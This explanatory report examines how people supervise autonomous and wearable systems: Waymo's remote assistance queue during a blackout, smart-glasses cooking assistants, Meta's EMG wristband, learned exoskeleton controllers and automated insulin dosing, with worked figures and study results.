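The person's own reaction time adds to this delay, which is a good reason to limit remote driving to low speeds. Tesla says in its letter that its staff can drive a car remotely as a last resort, at no more than 10 mph (16 km/h). Waymo has a tool that can move a stopped car onto the shoulder of a fast road at 2 mph, but says nobody has used it outside training.

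Teleoperation also needs more staff, because a person steering remotely can drive only one car at a time. *Introducing ROADS* (2025), a study of remote control at road works, found that people could handle several requests in parallel, within limits. Its participants were alert and rested, so the result may not hold at the end of a long shift.

On the night of the outage, the remote workers did more than give "advice". A car that waits at a junction for confirmation has a human in the loop, even though nobody touches its steering, because it doesn't move until a person answers.

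Incorrect remote guidance can matter as much as delayed guidance. *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), a report from Senator Edward J. Markey's office, cites a federal investigation into a Waymo car that illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign out after a remote worker gave it incorrect information. The car's ability to refuse unsafe suggestions did not prevent this. The report raises the possibility that a slow connection contributed, but offers no evidence that one did.

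Much of the report is about network delays, and it cites research linking a delay of 300 ms to danger in remote driving. When a stationary car requests help, the wait for a free worker matters far more, since a two-minute wait is 480 times as long as Waymo's 250 ms delay.

### How the queue grows

Waymo has not published its own figures, so the ones here are illustrative. Suppose ten people answer requests and each answer takes 30 seconds. The team can then answer 20 requests a minute. If 40 requests arrive each minute, the backlog grows by 20 a minute.

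backlog = (requests per minute − capacity per minute) × minutes

A new request has to wait for the team to clear everything ahead of it, which takes the backlog divided by the capacity.

| Time since the surge began | Backlog | Wait for a new request |
|---|---|---|
| 2 min | 40 | 2 min |
| 5 min | 100 | 5 min |
| 15 min | 300 | 15 min |

If the requests then fall to ten a minute, the backlog shrinks by only ten a minute and takes another half-hour to clear. A 15-minute surge therefore causes 45 minutes of delays. The real queue may have been worse, because stopped cars can create new problems for the cars behind them. According to a comment published by Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, some of the robotaxis were blocking one another. Staff may have to free such cars in a particular order, which is difficult if they treat each request separately.

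On an ordinary day, this team would seem to have more than enough staff. Suppose it supports 1,000 cars, and each has a 1% chance of needing help in any given minute. The team will get an average of ten requests a minute, which is half its capacity. If the cars' problems are independent, fewer than two minutes in a thousand will bring more than 20 requests, and the team will soon catch up.

During a power cut, requests for help are no longer independent, because every car in the area meets the same problem. If each car's chance of needing help rises to 4%, the team gets 40 requests a minute while the lights are out. Yet one such hour a year would raise the annual average only from 10 to 10.003 requests a minute, so a manager who planned from that average would not anticipate the worst hour.

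*Large-Area Emergency Lockdowns with Automated Driving Systems* (2024) describes the same problem on a national scale. It cites an estimate that 19,072 remote operators, working in shifts, could support all driving in the United States if each vehicle needed five minutes of help once every 397 hours. But in an emergency, 147,000 vehicles might need help at once. Even with every operator on duty, the last vehicle would wait at least 35 minutes for help.

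Daw and Hampshire (2019), in *Beyond Safety Drivers*, treat staffing as a trade-off between the number of remote workers, the reliability of the support and the safety of the cars. Hiring enough workers for the busiest hour of the year would leave most of them idle the rest of the time. It is cheaper to prevent a shared cause from producing hundreds of separate requests. If one person can tell every car at once that the power is out in a district, the rate of requests should fall sharply.

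### When stopping is unsafe

A car that can't continue is supposed to reach a "minimal risk condition", usually a controlled stop. Aurora's trucks pull off the motorway if nobody answers, and Motional's cars stop if they lose their connection. Stopping protects passengers and anyone in front of the car, but in traffic it can shift the risk to people further away, such as a patient waiting for an ambulance.

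A stop's safety depends on where the car stands, how long it stays and how many others stop nearby. During the building fire, the city messaged Waymo at 17:32 and 17:37 to keep cars away from the area. At 17:43, dispatchers asked Waymo to remove a car that would have done little harm at the kerb but was fully blocking Grant Avenue. Ten minutes later, one dispatcher was still on hold.

Each alternative to waiting has its own risks:

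- The car could go ahead as at a four-way stop if nobody answers within a set time. This would limit the delay but remove the human check in exactly the cases where the car was unsure.
- The car could pull over, provided that there is space and the way is clear. A driverless car run by Cruise stopped after hitting a pedestrian in 2023, then moved again and dragged the person 20 feet (6 m), as the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) recounts.
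- A remote driver could move it slowly, but this requires a free member of staff and a working network, and a disaster may leave the company without either.
- Firefighters or police could move it by hand, which takes them away from the emergency.

Since nearly all the stopped cars later drove away by themselves, most could probably have left the junction much sooner. A better fallback would be to clear the junction while the car can still drive safely, then wait for help. A car that may have hit someone should stay where it is.

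Philip Koopman, an expert on driverless-car safety, told Fortune (2025) that the incident looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software fault. He thought Waymo should have suspended the service as soon as its cars began having trouble, and he warned that an earthquake could leave thousands of robotaxis blocking the roads. An earlier suspension would probably have helped, but suspending service doesn't clear the streets by itself. The city's reports were most frequent in the two hours after Waymo stopped taking passengers. Zoox, another robotaxi company, says it monitors how busy its remote staff are and makes fewer cars available if necessary, which limits the queue for help in advance.

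### What Waymo changed

Waymo announced on 23 December that it would give its cars more information about regional outages so that they could cross dark junctions more decisively. By the end of January, it could mark a whole region as blacked out, which reduces the number of requests, and had set up an alert for sudden rises in requests about dark lights. At a city hearing in March, it apologised and described more training for hotline staff and a system for handling the most important problems first.

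Marking a region addresses the shared cause directly and probably helps more than adding a few staff. But one person's judgement then affects many cars, so a mistaken or outdated mark could cause the same error at many junctions. Marking a region is also specific to power cuts. After an earthquake, cars might need help with rubble or damaged bridges, and a single answer could not cover every street.

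### What regulators have asked for

The utilities commission asked Waymo how many cars had stopped, for how long and why. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reported that Waymo declined to give the number of stopped cars at a conference on 9 January. Waymo disclosed it three weeks later. The city wants companies to write emergency plans that expand as their fleets grow, test the plans with local agencies and share where cars stop and for how long.

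None of the seven companies that Senator Markey investigated would disclose how often remote staff help their cars. He has called for federal oversight, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026). He also objects to Waymo's use of staff in the Philippines who hold local driving licences, not American ones.

California adopted new rules on 28 April 2026. According to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), companies must answer emergency workers' calls within 30 seconds. When officials close an area electronically, a company has two minutes to direct its cars to leave. The emergency provisions took effect on 1 July (Digital Policy Alert, 2026). The rules also set training and licensing requirements for remote assistants and remote drivers,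 but the state accepts foreign licences.

These rules would have helped the dispatcher who spent 53 minutes on the phone, but they do less to shorten the queue. A company can answer a call in 30 seconds and still take much longer to move the car. The California State Assembly's summary mentions no minimum number of remote staff and no limit on how long a car may wait for an answer.

The new reporting duty has a similar gap, because it covers only "immobilizations", in which somebody has to retrieve the car or drive it away, in person or remotely. The great majority of the 1,593 long stops would not count, because the cars eventually drove on by themselves. The utilities commission collects data on stops of two minutes or more, but Waymo normally claims confidentiality for this data.

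### How many cars each remote worker supports

Public staffing figures are scarce. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) says that about 70 remote assistance workers were on duty worldwide at any given time in February, for a fleet of 3,000 cars. Waymo does not publish a ratio of workers to cars, and its representatives declined to give one at the March hearing. Elektroniktidningen's *40 robotaxi per operatör på Weride* (2026) reports a ratio that an industry newsletter calculated from the fleet and staff numbers, along with figures for two Chinese companies.

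| Company | Vehicles per remote worker | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 43 | The newsletter's calculation |
| WeRide | 40 | The company's figure for 2025, up from 10 a year earlier |
| WeRide in Saudi Arabia | 3 | Local operations in 2026 |
| Pony AI | 20 | Reported in 2026 |

A higher ratio can mean either that the cars need less help or that the company has less capacity in reserve, and it isn't clear from the figures which. The companies also drive in different places, which makes their ratios harder to compare. Waymo's ratio counts every car in its fleet, including parked ones. Some of its staff can't handle every kind of request, because only a specialist team in the United States deals with collisions and the most complex emergencies.

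The staffing ratio alone probably can't explain the disruption. If all 829 cars had sent one request at the same moment, and 70 people had each taken 30 seconds per answer, the last car would have waited about six minutes. Some cars blocked the road for much longer. Perhaps fewer staff were available, answers took longer, cars asked repeatedly or some were stuck for other reasons. To find out, a regulator would need the number of requests per minute and the time each car waited.

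The February figures may also be out of date. Waymo was then providing about 400,000 rides a week across all its cities. By September, it was providing roughly 357,000 a week in California alone (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*).

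## Smart glasses and wristbands: the wearer does the acting

The AI in smart glasses advises a person, who does the acting. This reverses the roles at Waymo, where remote workers advise a car that drives itself. Meta's AI glasses have a camera and microphones that pick up roughly what the wearer sees and hears. The wearer can ask the assistant about the scene, and it answers by voice or, on glasses with a display, in text. Meta has also developed a wristband that turns muscle signals into computer commands.

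### From the camera to the frying pan

*Vid2Coach* (Huh, Ashutosh and colleagues, 2025) describes a cooking assistant for blind and low-vision people that works through Meta's glasses. Suppose the wearer is frying bacon. The glasses stream video to a computer, which samples one image a second. Every five seconds, a vision-language model compares the latest five images with a description of how the finished step should look, derived from a how-to video. When the bacon looks golden brown, the assistant says so and asks whether the cook wants to move on. The cook takes the bacon out, and the next images show an empty pan.

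This loop is slow. A change that happens just after one check goes undetected until the next, five seconds later. If the analysis and the spoken sentence take another four seconds and the cook needs two to respond, the loop delay is 11 seconds. That is fast enough for browning bacon but too slow for milk that is about to boil over.

The loop closes only if the cook acts and the camera then captures the result. If cooks follow 80% of the suggestions and the camera captures the result in 70% of those cases, the assistant can detect the effect of only 56% of its advice. *AI Smart Glasses for Wearable Intelligence* (2026), a survey of the field, treats guidance to the user as one way an agent carries out an action and closes its loop, although guidance has no effect in the kitchen until the wearer acts on it.

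Seeing the result is hard because the camera points wherever the wearer's head does. Huh and colleagues tested how often the system correctly classified a step from an image as irrelevant, in progress or complete.

| Kind of action | Meta glasses, narrow view | GoPro camera, wide view |
|---|---|---|
| Quick, such as adding a cup of flour | 53% | 73% |
| Repeated, such as placing three scoops of dough | 60% | 80% |
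| Gradual, such as frying until golden brown | 100% | 100% |

The test covered only 90 images from six videos, and the GoPro pictures were also sharper. But a plausible reason for the low scores on quick actions is that people tip in the flour and immediately look elsewhere, so few images show it in the bowl.

### Is the assistant "embodied by the user"?

Fung and colleagues call wearable agents "embodied by the user", meaning that the AI perceives the world from the wearer's position and helps the wearer act in it. They also draw on the philosopher Maurice Merleau-Ponty, who held that people are their bodies rather than merely occupying them.

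The phrase is reasonable as a description of the person and the glasses together. The wearer carries the camera from room to room, and the assistant can ask the wearer to turn towards an object.

Describing the wearer as the AI's body is misleading about the AI alone. A motor turns a command into movement predictably, whereas a person interprets advice, weighs it and may do something else. The assistant also lacks the wearer's proprioception, so it cannot feel that a pan is heavy or a handle is slippery. Merleau-Ponty's idea concerns a person's relation to their own body, which glasses do not acquire by sharing the person's view. The assistant is closer to the kitten on the trolley, which saw the world move but did not do the walking, although the assistant, unlike the kitten, can ask its partner to turn.

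In the cooking tests, some participants found it hard to flip a pancake without seeing it, even when the assistant's feedback was timely and accurate, because the feedback did not improve their control of the spatula.

The assistant can act directly on software and connected devices, for example by sending a message, setting a timer or switching on a light. It then works like the software agents described earlier, but it must also work out what the request refers to before it can call the right tool. *AI Smart Glasses for Wearable Intelligence* points out that the target may be a physical object or something the wearer mentioned earlier.

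### Guessing what the wearer wants

An assistant saves little effort if the wearer has to spell out every request. In *Benchmarking Egocentric Multimodal Goal Inference for Assistive Wearable Agents*, Veerabadran, Xiao and colleagues (2025) tested whether models could infer the request from the situation. For their benchmark, WAGIBench, 348 people wore Meta's Aria research glasses and acted out 165 scripted situations, producing 3,477 recordings that total 29 hours. In one situation, a person puts an object in a recycling bin while holding another of a different kind, and the model should infer that the person wants a web search on whether the second object is recyclable.

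Each recording comes with video, sound, the contents of seven apps such as a calendar and messages, and a history of the same person's earlier recordings. Language models generated the app contents to protect the participants' privacy. Not every source is useful in every case, so a model has to ignore a lot of irrelevant material.

| Test | Humans | Best model |
|---|---|---|
| Choose among four clearly different goals | 97% | 91% |
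| Choose among four similar goals | 93% | 84% |
| State the goal without options | Not tested | 55% |

The first two rows come from 584 questions that people could answer from the video and sound alone, and random guessing would score 25%. The last row comes from the full set of recordings, where the best model was GPT-4.1. Another language model marked each answer 1 for very relevant, 0.5 for borderline or 0 for irrelevant. The 55% result is the average mark, which includes half marks for borderline answers, although Veerabadran and colleagues describe it as how often the model produced relevant goals.

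The last test is the most realistic, because an assistant in a real kitchen isn't given four options to choose from. All the models are from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may score higher. Size mattered a great deal, however. In one family of models, the 72-billion-parameter version scored 50%, while the 3-billion-parameter version, the kind that could run on the glasses themselves, scored 25%.

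Sound helped the models more than app contents or history did, but it also caused errors. One man said he was looking for his keys, but the speech software transcribed nothing and the model missed the goal.

WAGIBench also assumes that the wearer has already asked for help. Each recording has a goal to find, but ordinary life includes long stretches when an assistant should stay quiet.

### Does step-by-step guidance reduce mistakes?

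Huh and colleagues had eight blind or low-vision people cook in their own kitchens. Each made one dish with Vid2Coach and another with their usual methods, which included the original video, its transcript and any app or remote human helper they wanted. The dishes were eggs Benedict and a bread flapjack, chosen because few people know them by heart.

The cooks made about 60% fewer mistakes with Vid2Coach than with their usual methods (an average of 4.38, compared with 11.00). Five of the eight finished the recipe with it, and only one finished without it. They also reported less mental effort and frustration with it.

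The camera's contribution is less clear. Vid2Coach also split the recipe into short steps, described what the cook in the video was doing, suggested non-visual techniques and let people move between steps by voice. Participants rated these instructions as much more helpful than their usual ones, but their ratings of the feedback did not differ significantly between the two conditions. Clearer instructions alone, read out by an ordinary speaker, might have prevented many of the mistakes.

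Research on augmented reality (AR), which overlays instructions on the wearer's view, mostly supports the finding about errors. According to *Design and Implementation of the Transparent, Interpretable, and Multimodal (TIM) AR Personal Assistant* (2025), most earlier studies found that such guidance reduces errors, but their results on whether it saves time are mixed. A later survey, *Smart Glasses for Ubiquitous Computing* (2026), describes an assistant that reduced frustration without significantly shortening the task. The time spent listening to advice and confirming each step may cancel out the time saved by making fewer mistakes.

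### Why unprompted help is difficult

An assistant that speaks first has to recognise that something is wrong, decide whether it matters and speak in time. Ye, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested RegulAR, an AR headset assistant designed to do this. Twelve people each made microwaved scrambled eggs and scented candles, using RegulAR for one task and a simpler assistant for the other. Both assistants used the same vision-language model, but RegulAR also kept a graph of which steps were complete and which steps depended on them.

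The graph prevented many false alarms. The error counts imply that the simpler assistant raised about 57 alarms over skipped steps, 45 of them false, while RegulAR raised about 21, five of them false.

RegulAR also estimates how much an error matters before deciding how prominently to show it:

impact = 1 − (1 − r₁)(1 − r₂)…

Each affected step has a value *r* between 0 and 1, which combines the risk of the error with the step's importance. A step is more important if many later steps depend on it. If an error affects two steps with values of 0.3 and 0.5, the impact is 1 − 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.65. Several small errors can therefore add up to a prominent warning, but the total never exceeds 1.

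Six of the 12 participants noticed that some of RegulAR's interventions came too late. Like Vid2Coach, RegulAR checks the images every five seconds, but a cook can put too much salt in the eggs in two seconds. A late warning is then nearly useless, because the cook can't take the salt out.

More frequent checks would catch more errors but also allow more false alarms. A check every five seconds adds up to 720 an hour, so even a 1% false-alarm rate would interrupt the wearer needlessly about seven times an hour. People also differ in how much interruption they accept. Some of Ye and colleagues' participants wanted help only on request, while others liked continuous guidance.

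Continuous sensing also drains the battery. Huh and colleagues give the battery life of Meta's glasses as 50 minutes, barely longer than the 45 minutes they allowed for a recipe. At that rate, an eight-hour day would take nearly ten full charges. Heat is another limit, because electronics turn almost all the energy they use into heat, and glasses have little surface area to release it. A bigger battery would make the glasses run longer, but a much more powerful processor would still get uncomfortably hot against the wearer's temple.

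Designers can move the heavy computing off the glasses to another machine. This saves power on the glasses, but it requires a connection and sends camera footage to that machine. *Pro²Assist* (2026) describes AR glasses that work with a separate server and use a motion-based method to make continuous sensing more efficient. In a trial with 20 people, 90% found the system's unprompted help useful.

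### A wristband that reads muscle signals

When someone moves a finger, nerves activate muscles in the forearm, and the muscle fibres produce small voltages. Surface electromyography measures these voltages with electrodes on the skin. *A generic non-invasive neuromotor interface for human-computer interaction* (Kaifosh and Reardon, *Nature*, 2025) describes Meta's research wristband, which has 48 electrode pins arranged to give 16 recording channels. It takes 2,000 readings a second and sends them to a computer by Bluetooth. Because the band measures muscle activity instead of filming the hand, it works in the dark or, as Meta's *Control Shift* puts it, with the "hand resting comfortably at your side".

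The difficult part is the decoder, the algorithm that turns the recordings into an intended gesture or letter. Wrists differ in anatomy, and signals from the same wrist change each time the wearer puts the band on. Kaifosh and Reardon first trained a separate decoder for each of 100 people. For 98% of them, their own decoder worked better than anyone else's.

The team then pooled recordings from between 162 and 6,627 people, depending on the task. Participants took the band off and repositioned it between sessions, so the training data included many slightly different placements. Accuracy rose steadily with the number of people. In the trained gesture network, later layers responded more to the gesture itself than to who made it or where the band sat. A new wearer can therefore use the decoder without calibrating it.

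The tests used people with no meaningful experience of such a decoder on the task. The speeds are medians.

| Task | New wearers | Wristband | Other methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move a cursor to a target | 17 | 0.66 targets a second, or 1.51 s each | 0.68 s each with a laptop trackpad |
| Make finger and thumb gestures | 24 | 0.88 a second | 1.45 a second with a game controller |
| Write by hand without a pen | 20 | 20.9 words a minute | 25.1 without a decoder, 36 on a phone keyboard |

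A 12-word message would take 34 seconds with the wristband and 20 on a phone. The wristband is slower than every alternative in the table, so it is mainly useful when a person can't conveniently hold or look at another device.

Twenty minutes of a wearer's own handwriting recordings still improved the median performance of a decoder trained on 6,400 people by 16%. This adjustment usually made the decoder worse for other people. Personal data helps less as the shared training set grows, but each minute of it replaces more data from others. Matching the benefit of 14,000 minutes of other people's data took 20 minutes of personal data for a decoder trained on 25 people, but only one minute for a decoder trained on 200.

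The wristband creates a closed loop, but the person controls it. Wearers watched the cursor or text on the screen, adjusted their movements and got faster with practice. The electrodes only record, so if an assistant tells the wearer to turn off a tap, the band may register the wrist turning but can't turn it. The band therefore gives the AI another input channel but no actuator, unlike a wearable with a motor or pump.

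Wristband gestures could help where speech fails. During the cooking tests, sizzling bacon and kitchen fans drowned out some commands, and Vid2Coach once misrecognized "It's fun" as "It's done" and moved to the next step. A pinch would have avoided that mistake, though the wristband's speed tests used computer tasks, not cooking.

In the *Nature* tests, the system detected the expected gesture 89% to 95% of the time, depending on the gesture, and wearers caused some of the errors. About 4% of leftward thumb swipes registered as taps, so if a designer used a left swipe for "no" and a tap for "yes", the system would treat roughly one refusal in 24 as consent. That mistake would matter much more if the wearer were declining a payment than if they were declining to move to the next step of a recipe.

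### Refusing advice and following it anyway

The wearer carries out every physical action, which keeps a human in the loop. They can ignore a suggestion, ask a question or take the glasses off. This gives them more control than anyone has over a walking robot, but it works only if they recognise bad advice.

In one cooking test, Vid2Coach told the cook to carry on when some slices of bacon were done and others were still raw, and the finished slices burned. It also repeatedly misjudged a pancake whose underside was already brown, because the camera showed only the top. In Ye and colleagues' study, the simpler assistant kept telling one participant to add milk that was already in the bowl, and the egg mixture ended up too thin.

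These are individual cases, so they don't show how often people follow wrong advice. Researchers could measure that in a controlled test by inserting known errors into the guidance and counting how many people act on them. Interviews suggest why people follow wrong advice. Participants placed high trust in AR instructions, partly because the overlays seemed to be part of the task. *From Following to Understanding* (2025), which reports the interviews, warns that novices may accept such instructions uncritically and overlook hazards, especially if the display narrows their attention.

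The people who benefit most from the assistant may also be the least able to check its answers. A blind cook may be using it because they can't check the bacon by looking, as a sighted cook could. Vid2Coach reduces this dependence by suggesting that cooks use touch, smell or sound when the camera isn't enough. One blind cook in its preliminary study avoided AI feedback altogether because she considered those senses more reliable.

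### People in front of the camera

A bystander has much less control than the wearer. They can't decline a suggestion or pause the assistant, and may not know that it is analysing the conversation. Fung and colleagues count privacy and security among the critical ethical issues for embodied agents, yet they also want wearable assistants to monitor the surroundings continuously and remember events over long periods. These features would help a wearer find lost keys, but would also collect more information about other people.

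It took a lot of work to avoid recording bystanders for WAGIBench, and a wearer on a crowded train can do almost none of it. The participants consented to the public release of their data, removed identifying details from the scene beforehand, and made sure that no other participants were in the background. The team blurred faces and number plates, and at least three people reviewed each video.

Recording laws protect bystanders unevenly. In the United States, federal law generally allows people to record a conversation they take part in, while California requires the consent of everyone in a confidential conversation. An assistant that listens all day would also pick up private conversations between other people, which the federal permission for participants doesn't cover.

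## Exoskeletons and insulin pumps: devices that act on the wearer

Some wearables act directly on the wearer's body, while smart glasses can only advise. A powered hip exoskeleton pushes and pulls on the thighs as its wearer walks. An automated insulin pump delivers insulin under the skin of someone with diabetes. The two work at very different speeds. An insulin system typically takes a glucose reading every five minutes, and a fast exoskeleton issues 30,000 commands in that time.

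### From thigh movement to torque

Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Experiment-free exoskeleton assistance via learning in simulation*, describe a 3.2 kg exoskeleton with a motor at each hip. A motion sensor on each thigh measures the thigh's angle and how fast that angle is changing. Every 10 ms, a small neural network receives these two values for both legs, plus the values from the previous three time steps, which makes 16 numbers in all. It outputs a target angle for each motor, and a simple formula turns the target into torque, or turning force:

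torque = 50 × (target angle − present angle) − 14.14 × angular speed

Angles are in radians and torque is in newton metres (N m). If the target is 0.3 radians (17°) ahead of the present angle and the joint is turning at 0.5 radians per second, the torque is 15 − 7.1 = 7.9 N m. The target only sets how hard the motor pushes, so the leg doesn't have to reach it. The peak torque is 18 N m.

Many earlier controllers identified the activity, then divided each stride into phases and applied a separate hand-tuned rule to each phase. Luo and colleagues' network has no such steps. In one trial, a participant sped up from a slow walk to a run, slowed down and climbed seven stairs, and the same network adjusted the torque throughout.

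### Training with a simulated wearer

Engineers can also tune an exoskeleton by adjusting its torque while they measure a real person's energy use. This can take more than half an hour of walking per person, and they have to repeat it for each new wearer and activity. Luo and colleagues avoided these sessions by training three networks together in a simulation:

- One moved a virtual person's joints to imitate ten-second recordings of somebody walking, running and climbing stairs.
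- One worked out how strongly each of the virtual person's 208 muscles had to contract to produce those movements.
- One controlled the virtual exoskeleton. It earned rewards for reducing muscle effort, provided that the virtual person kept their balance and kept to the recorded movement.

The exoskeleton network also earned a reward for smooth commands, which depended on

a(t) − 2a(t−1) + a(t−2)

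where a(t) is the newest target angle and the other two are the targets just before it. Targets of 10°, 12° and 14° give 14 − 24 + 10 = 0, which earns the full reward. Targets of 10°, 12° and 18° give 4, and the reward falls.

The team designed the simulation so that the controller would also work on a real wearer. They modelled the straps as springs and dampers, because soft straps don't pass on all of a motor's torque. They also randomly varied the exoskeleton's mass and friction, the sensor delay and the muscle strength, so that the controller would not depend on one exact body. The simulation calculated the effort of every muscle, but the exoskeleton network received only readings that real thigh sensors could supply. Training took just under eight hours on one graphics processor, and the team then used the network on the physical device without further tuning.

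### How much energy the wearer saves

Researchers usually judge a walking exoskeleton by net metabolic rate, the energy a person uses beyond what they need to stand still. Luo and colleagues tested eight able-bodied people in each of three activities, in five-minute sessions. Compared with wearing no exoskeleton, participants used 24.3% less energy walking at 1.25 m/s, 13.1% less running at 2 m/s and 15.4% less climbing stairs. Every participant saved energy in every activity. Two of the researchers are co-inventors on intellectual property related to the controller, and one of them has a financial interest in a company he co-founded.

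Later results for healthy walkers are more modest. In *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning of Co-Adaptive Hip Exoskeleton Control*, Yuan, Wolf and colleagues (2026) trained a controller with a more detailed virtual person, which had 304 muscle actuators and varied in height, weight, strength and gait. They tested it on eight healthy adults at the same walking speed. Wearing the device with its motors off raised energy use by 13.1%. Switching on the assistance cut energy use by 18.3% from that higher level, to 7.4% below walking without the device. The 7.4% difference was not statistically significant, and two of the eight participants used more energy with assistance than without the device.

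The same eight people also tried a controller from *Staged Multi-Agent Training for Human-Exoskeleton Co-Adaptation* (2026), which was trained on a much simpler virtual body with 26 muscles. It saved 9.1% compared with no device, and all eight participants benefited. The more detailed virtual body therefore gave no clear advantage in this group.

| Controller | Participants | Activity | Energy use compared with no device |
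|---|---|---|---|
| Luo and colleagues, trained in simulation | 8 able-bodied people | Walking | −24.3% |
| The same | 8 able-bodied people | Running | −13.1% |
| The same | 8 able-bodied people | Stair climbing | −15.4% |
| Yuan and colleagues, 304 muscle actuators | 8 healthy adults | Walking | −7.4%, not significant |
| Earlier staged training, 26 muscles | The same 8 adults | Walking | −9.1% |

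The hardware probably explains part of the gap between the 2024 and 2026 results. Yuan and colleagues used a device that weighs 5.94 kg, almost twice as much as Luo and colleagues', and limited its torque to 12 N m.

Yuan and colleagues also compared two rewards in simulation. One rewarded the controller for reducing the energy used by the hip muscles. The other added a bonus for mechanical power that the motors put into the movement. The simulated muscles used 8.8% less energy with the bonus and 13.8% less without it, so the bonus seemed to do harm. But the team trained the controller with the bonus first, then removed the bonus and trained the same controller further, so some of the improvement may come from the extra training.

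### Results with stroke survivors

People with weakness on one side after a stroke use about 60% more energy to walk than healthy people do, so they have more to gain from an exoskeleton. In *Portable Hip Exoskeleton Improves Walking Economy for Stroke Survivors*, Pruyn, Murray and colleagues (2026) tested a 2.63 kg device on seven stroke survivors. The participants used 18% less energy with it than without it, and all seven improved. They walked on a treadmill with one hand resting on a rail, so the result may not apply to hills or rough pavements. The device also made their steps less equal in length.

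An experimenter, rather than a learned controller, set the timing and strength of this exoskeleton's torque for each leg while watching the participant walk and a live estimate of the motors' power. After each change, the experimenter asked whether it felt better or worse, then continued in the same direction or reversed the change. The best result with patients among these studies therefore came from the slow, individual tuning that simulation is supposed to replace.

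Learned controllers have had much less testing with patients. Luo and colleagues say their controller is not directly applicable to people with impaired gait. *Towards Data-Driven Adaptive Exoskeleton Assistance for Post-stroke Gait* (2025) reports promising results, but from treadmill data on four stroke survivors and one trial of a prototype ankle device. *Two-Stage Personalized Gait Phase Estimation in Stroke Survivors During Exoskeleton-Assisted Walking* (2026) uses patients' data but evaluates its method offline, so the estimates did not control the device the patients wore. *Musculoskeletal Motion Imitation for Learning Joint-Agnostic Exoskeleton Controllers* (2026) describes how to train assistance for a particular impaired gait in simulation by adjusting the model of the wearer's body.

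Saving energy while wearing a device is also different from the aim of rehabilitation, which is to walk better after taking it off. *Effects of wearable lower-limb robotic exoskeleton–assisted gait training* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) pooled randomised trials of this training after stroke because its comparative effects remained uncertain.

### When the person and the controller both adapt

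When an exoskeleton pushes their legs, people use their muscles differently and change the timing of their walk, often without noticing. According to *Identifying the Key Biomechanical Features of Movement Adaptation during Exoskeleton-Assisted Locomotion* (2026), researchers don't yet understand well what drives this adaptation or where it ends. It can also be slow. Pruyn and colleagues' participants had at least one training session before the measurements, with further sessions about a week apart. A five-minute test may therefore underestimate a new controller.

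The problem gets harder if the controller is learning too. Suppose the exoskeleton pushes 100 ms too early. The wearer shifts their stride to correct a fraction *h* of the error, and the controller shifts the push to correct a fraction *c* of the same error. The error at the next attempt is

new error = (1 − h − c) × old error

| Wearer corrects | Controller corrects | New error |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0% | 50 ms early |
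| 50% | 50% | None |
| 90% | 90% | 80 ms late |
| 110% | 110% | 120 ms late, and growing |

Either one alone could correct by 110% and still shrink the error from 100 ms to 10 ms, but when both do, they overshoot further each time. Real adaptation is more complicated, but Yuan and colleagues report that in simulation, training the virtual person and the exoskeleton at once can similarly lead to oscillating torque or badly timed help. They therefore taught the virtual person to walk before adding the exoskeleton.

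Luo's and Yuan's teams kept their networks' parameters fixed once the controllers were on a real person, so only the wearer adapted. This prevents the wearer and controller from adapting against each other, but the controller can't learn an unusual gait. In *Continual Online Personalization of Exoskeleton Control via Manifold-Aware Experience Replay*, Song and Kang (2026) let their controller keep learning. Its network estimates gait phase, meaning how far through a stride the leg is, and a preset curve converts the phase into torque. After every third heel strike, the system calculates what the correct phases were and updates only the network's last layer, to preserve what the other layers have learned about walking in general.

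A controller that learns continually can also lose what it learned earlier. If someone walks slowly on flat ground for five minutes, the updates may fit the controller so closely to that activity that its timing is wrong when the person reaches a slope. Song and Kang's system stores examples of earlier strides, checks which ones the network now handles worst and includes up to four of them in each update. Compared with updating without stored strides, this improved torque accuracy by 40% and phase accuracy by 60%.

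The nine participants were able-bodied and imitated a stroke survivor's gait by wearing a knee brace and stepping to a metronome. Unlike theirs, a patient's nervous system may not adapt normally. The set-up also relied on a treadmill to detect heel strikes and on the experimenters' schedule to select the torque curve for each slope and speed.

### Glucose, prediction and dose

People with type 1 diabetes make little or no insulin, the hormone that lowers blood glucose. In an automated insulin delivery loop, a sensor under the skin measures glucose, a controller predicts future glucose levels and calculates a dose, and a pump delivers it. The usual goal is to keep glucose between 3.9 and 10 mmol/L. Researchers report time in range, the percentage of time a person spends between these limits.

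The controller can respond to a reading within minutes, but injected rapid-acting insulin typically takes an hour or more to reach its full effect and continues to work for several hours. A controller that used only the latest reading would therefore keep adding insulin before earlier doses had taken full effect.

If a person's glucose is 13 mmol/L, the target is 7, and one unit of insulin eventually lowers glucose by 3 mmol/L, the person needs 6 ÷ 3 = 2 units. Five minutes after the dose, their glucose has barely changed. A controller that ignored the first dose would give another 2 units, and 2 more after the next reading. The total of 6 units is enough to lower glucose by 18 mmol/L, which is more than the starting level of 13, and the overdose could be fatal if untreated.

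A safer rule subtracts the insulin that has yet to act:

dose = (glucose − target) ÷ effect of one unit − insulin still active

If the second reading is 13.3 mmol/L and nearly all of the first dose is still active, the new dose is 2.1 − 2.0 = 0.1 units. The controller can't measure active insulin, so it estimates the amount from past doses and an assumption about how quickly this person absorbs them.

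### Why meals are hard

Food can raise glucose faster than injected insulin can lower it. By the time the sensor shows a clear rise, the best moment for a dose has passed. A large late dose may still be working after the body has absorbed the meal, causing glucose to fall too low. Most systems are therefore hybrids, which adjust insulin automatically between meals but rely on the user to announce each meal and its carbohydrates in advance.

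*Fully closed‐loop control with ultra‐rapid versus standard insulin lispro*, a 2025 trial, tested how the CamAPS FX system controlled insulin pumps without warning of a meal. Adults with type 1 diabetes ate a standard meal at 11:00 without a mealtime dose. Among the 17 people analysed, glucose was in the target range for 39.9% of the eight-hour session with standard insulin and 49.3% with a faster insulin, but the difference was not statistically significant. The system safely limited the time glucose was too low with both insulins, but it responded too slowly to prevent high glucose.

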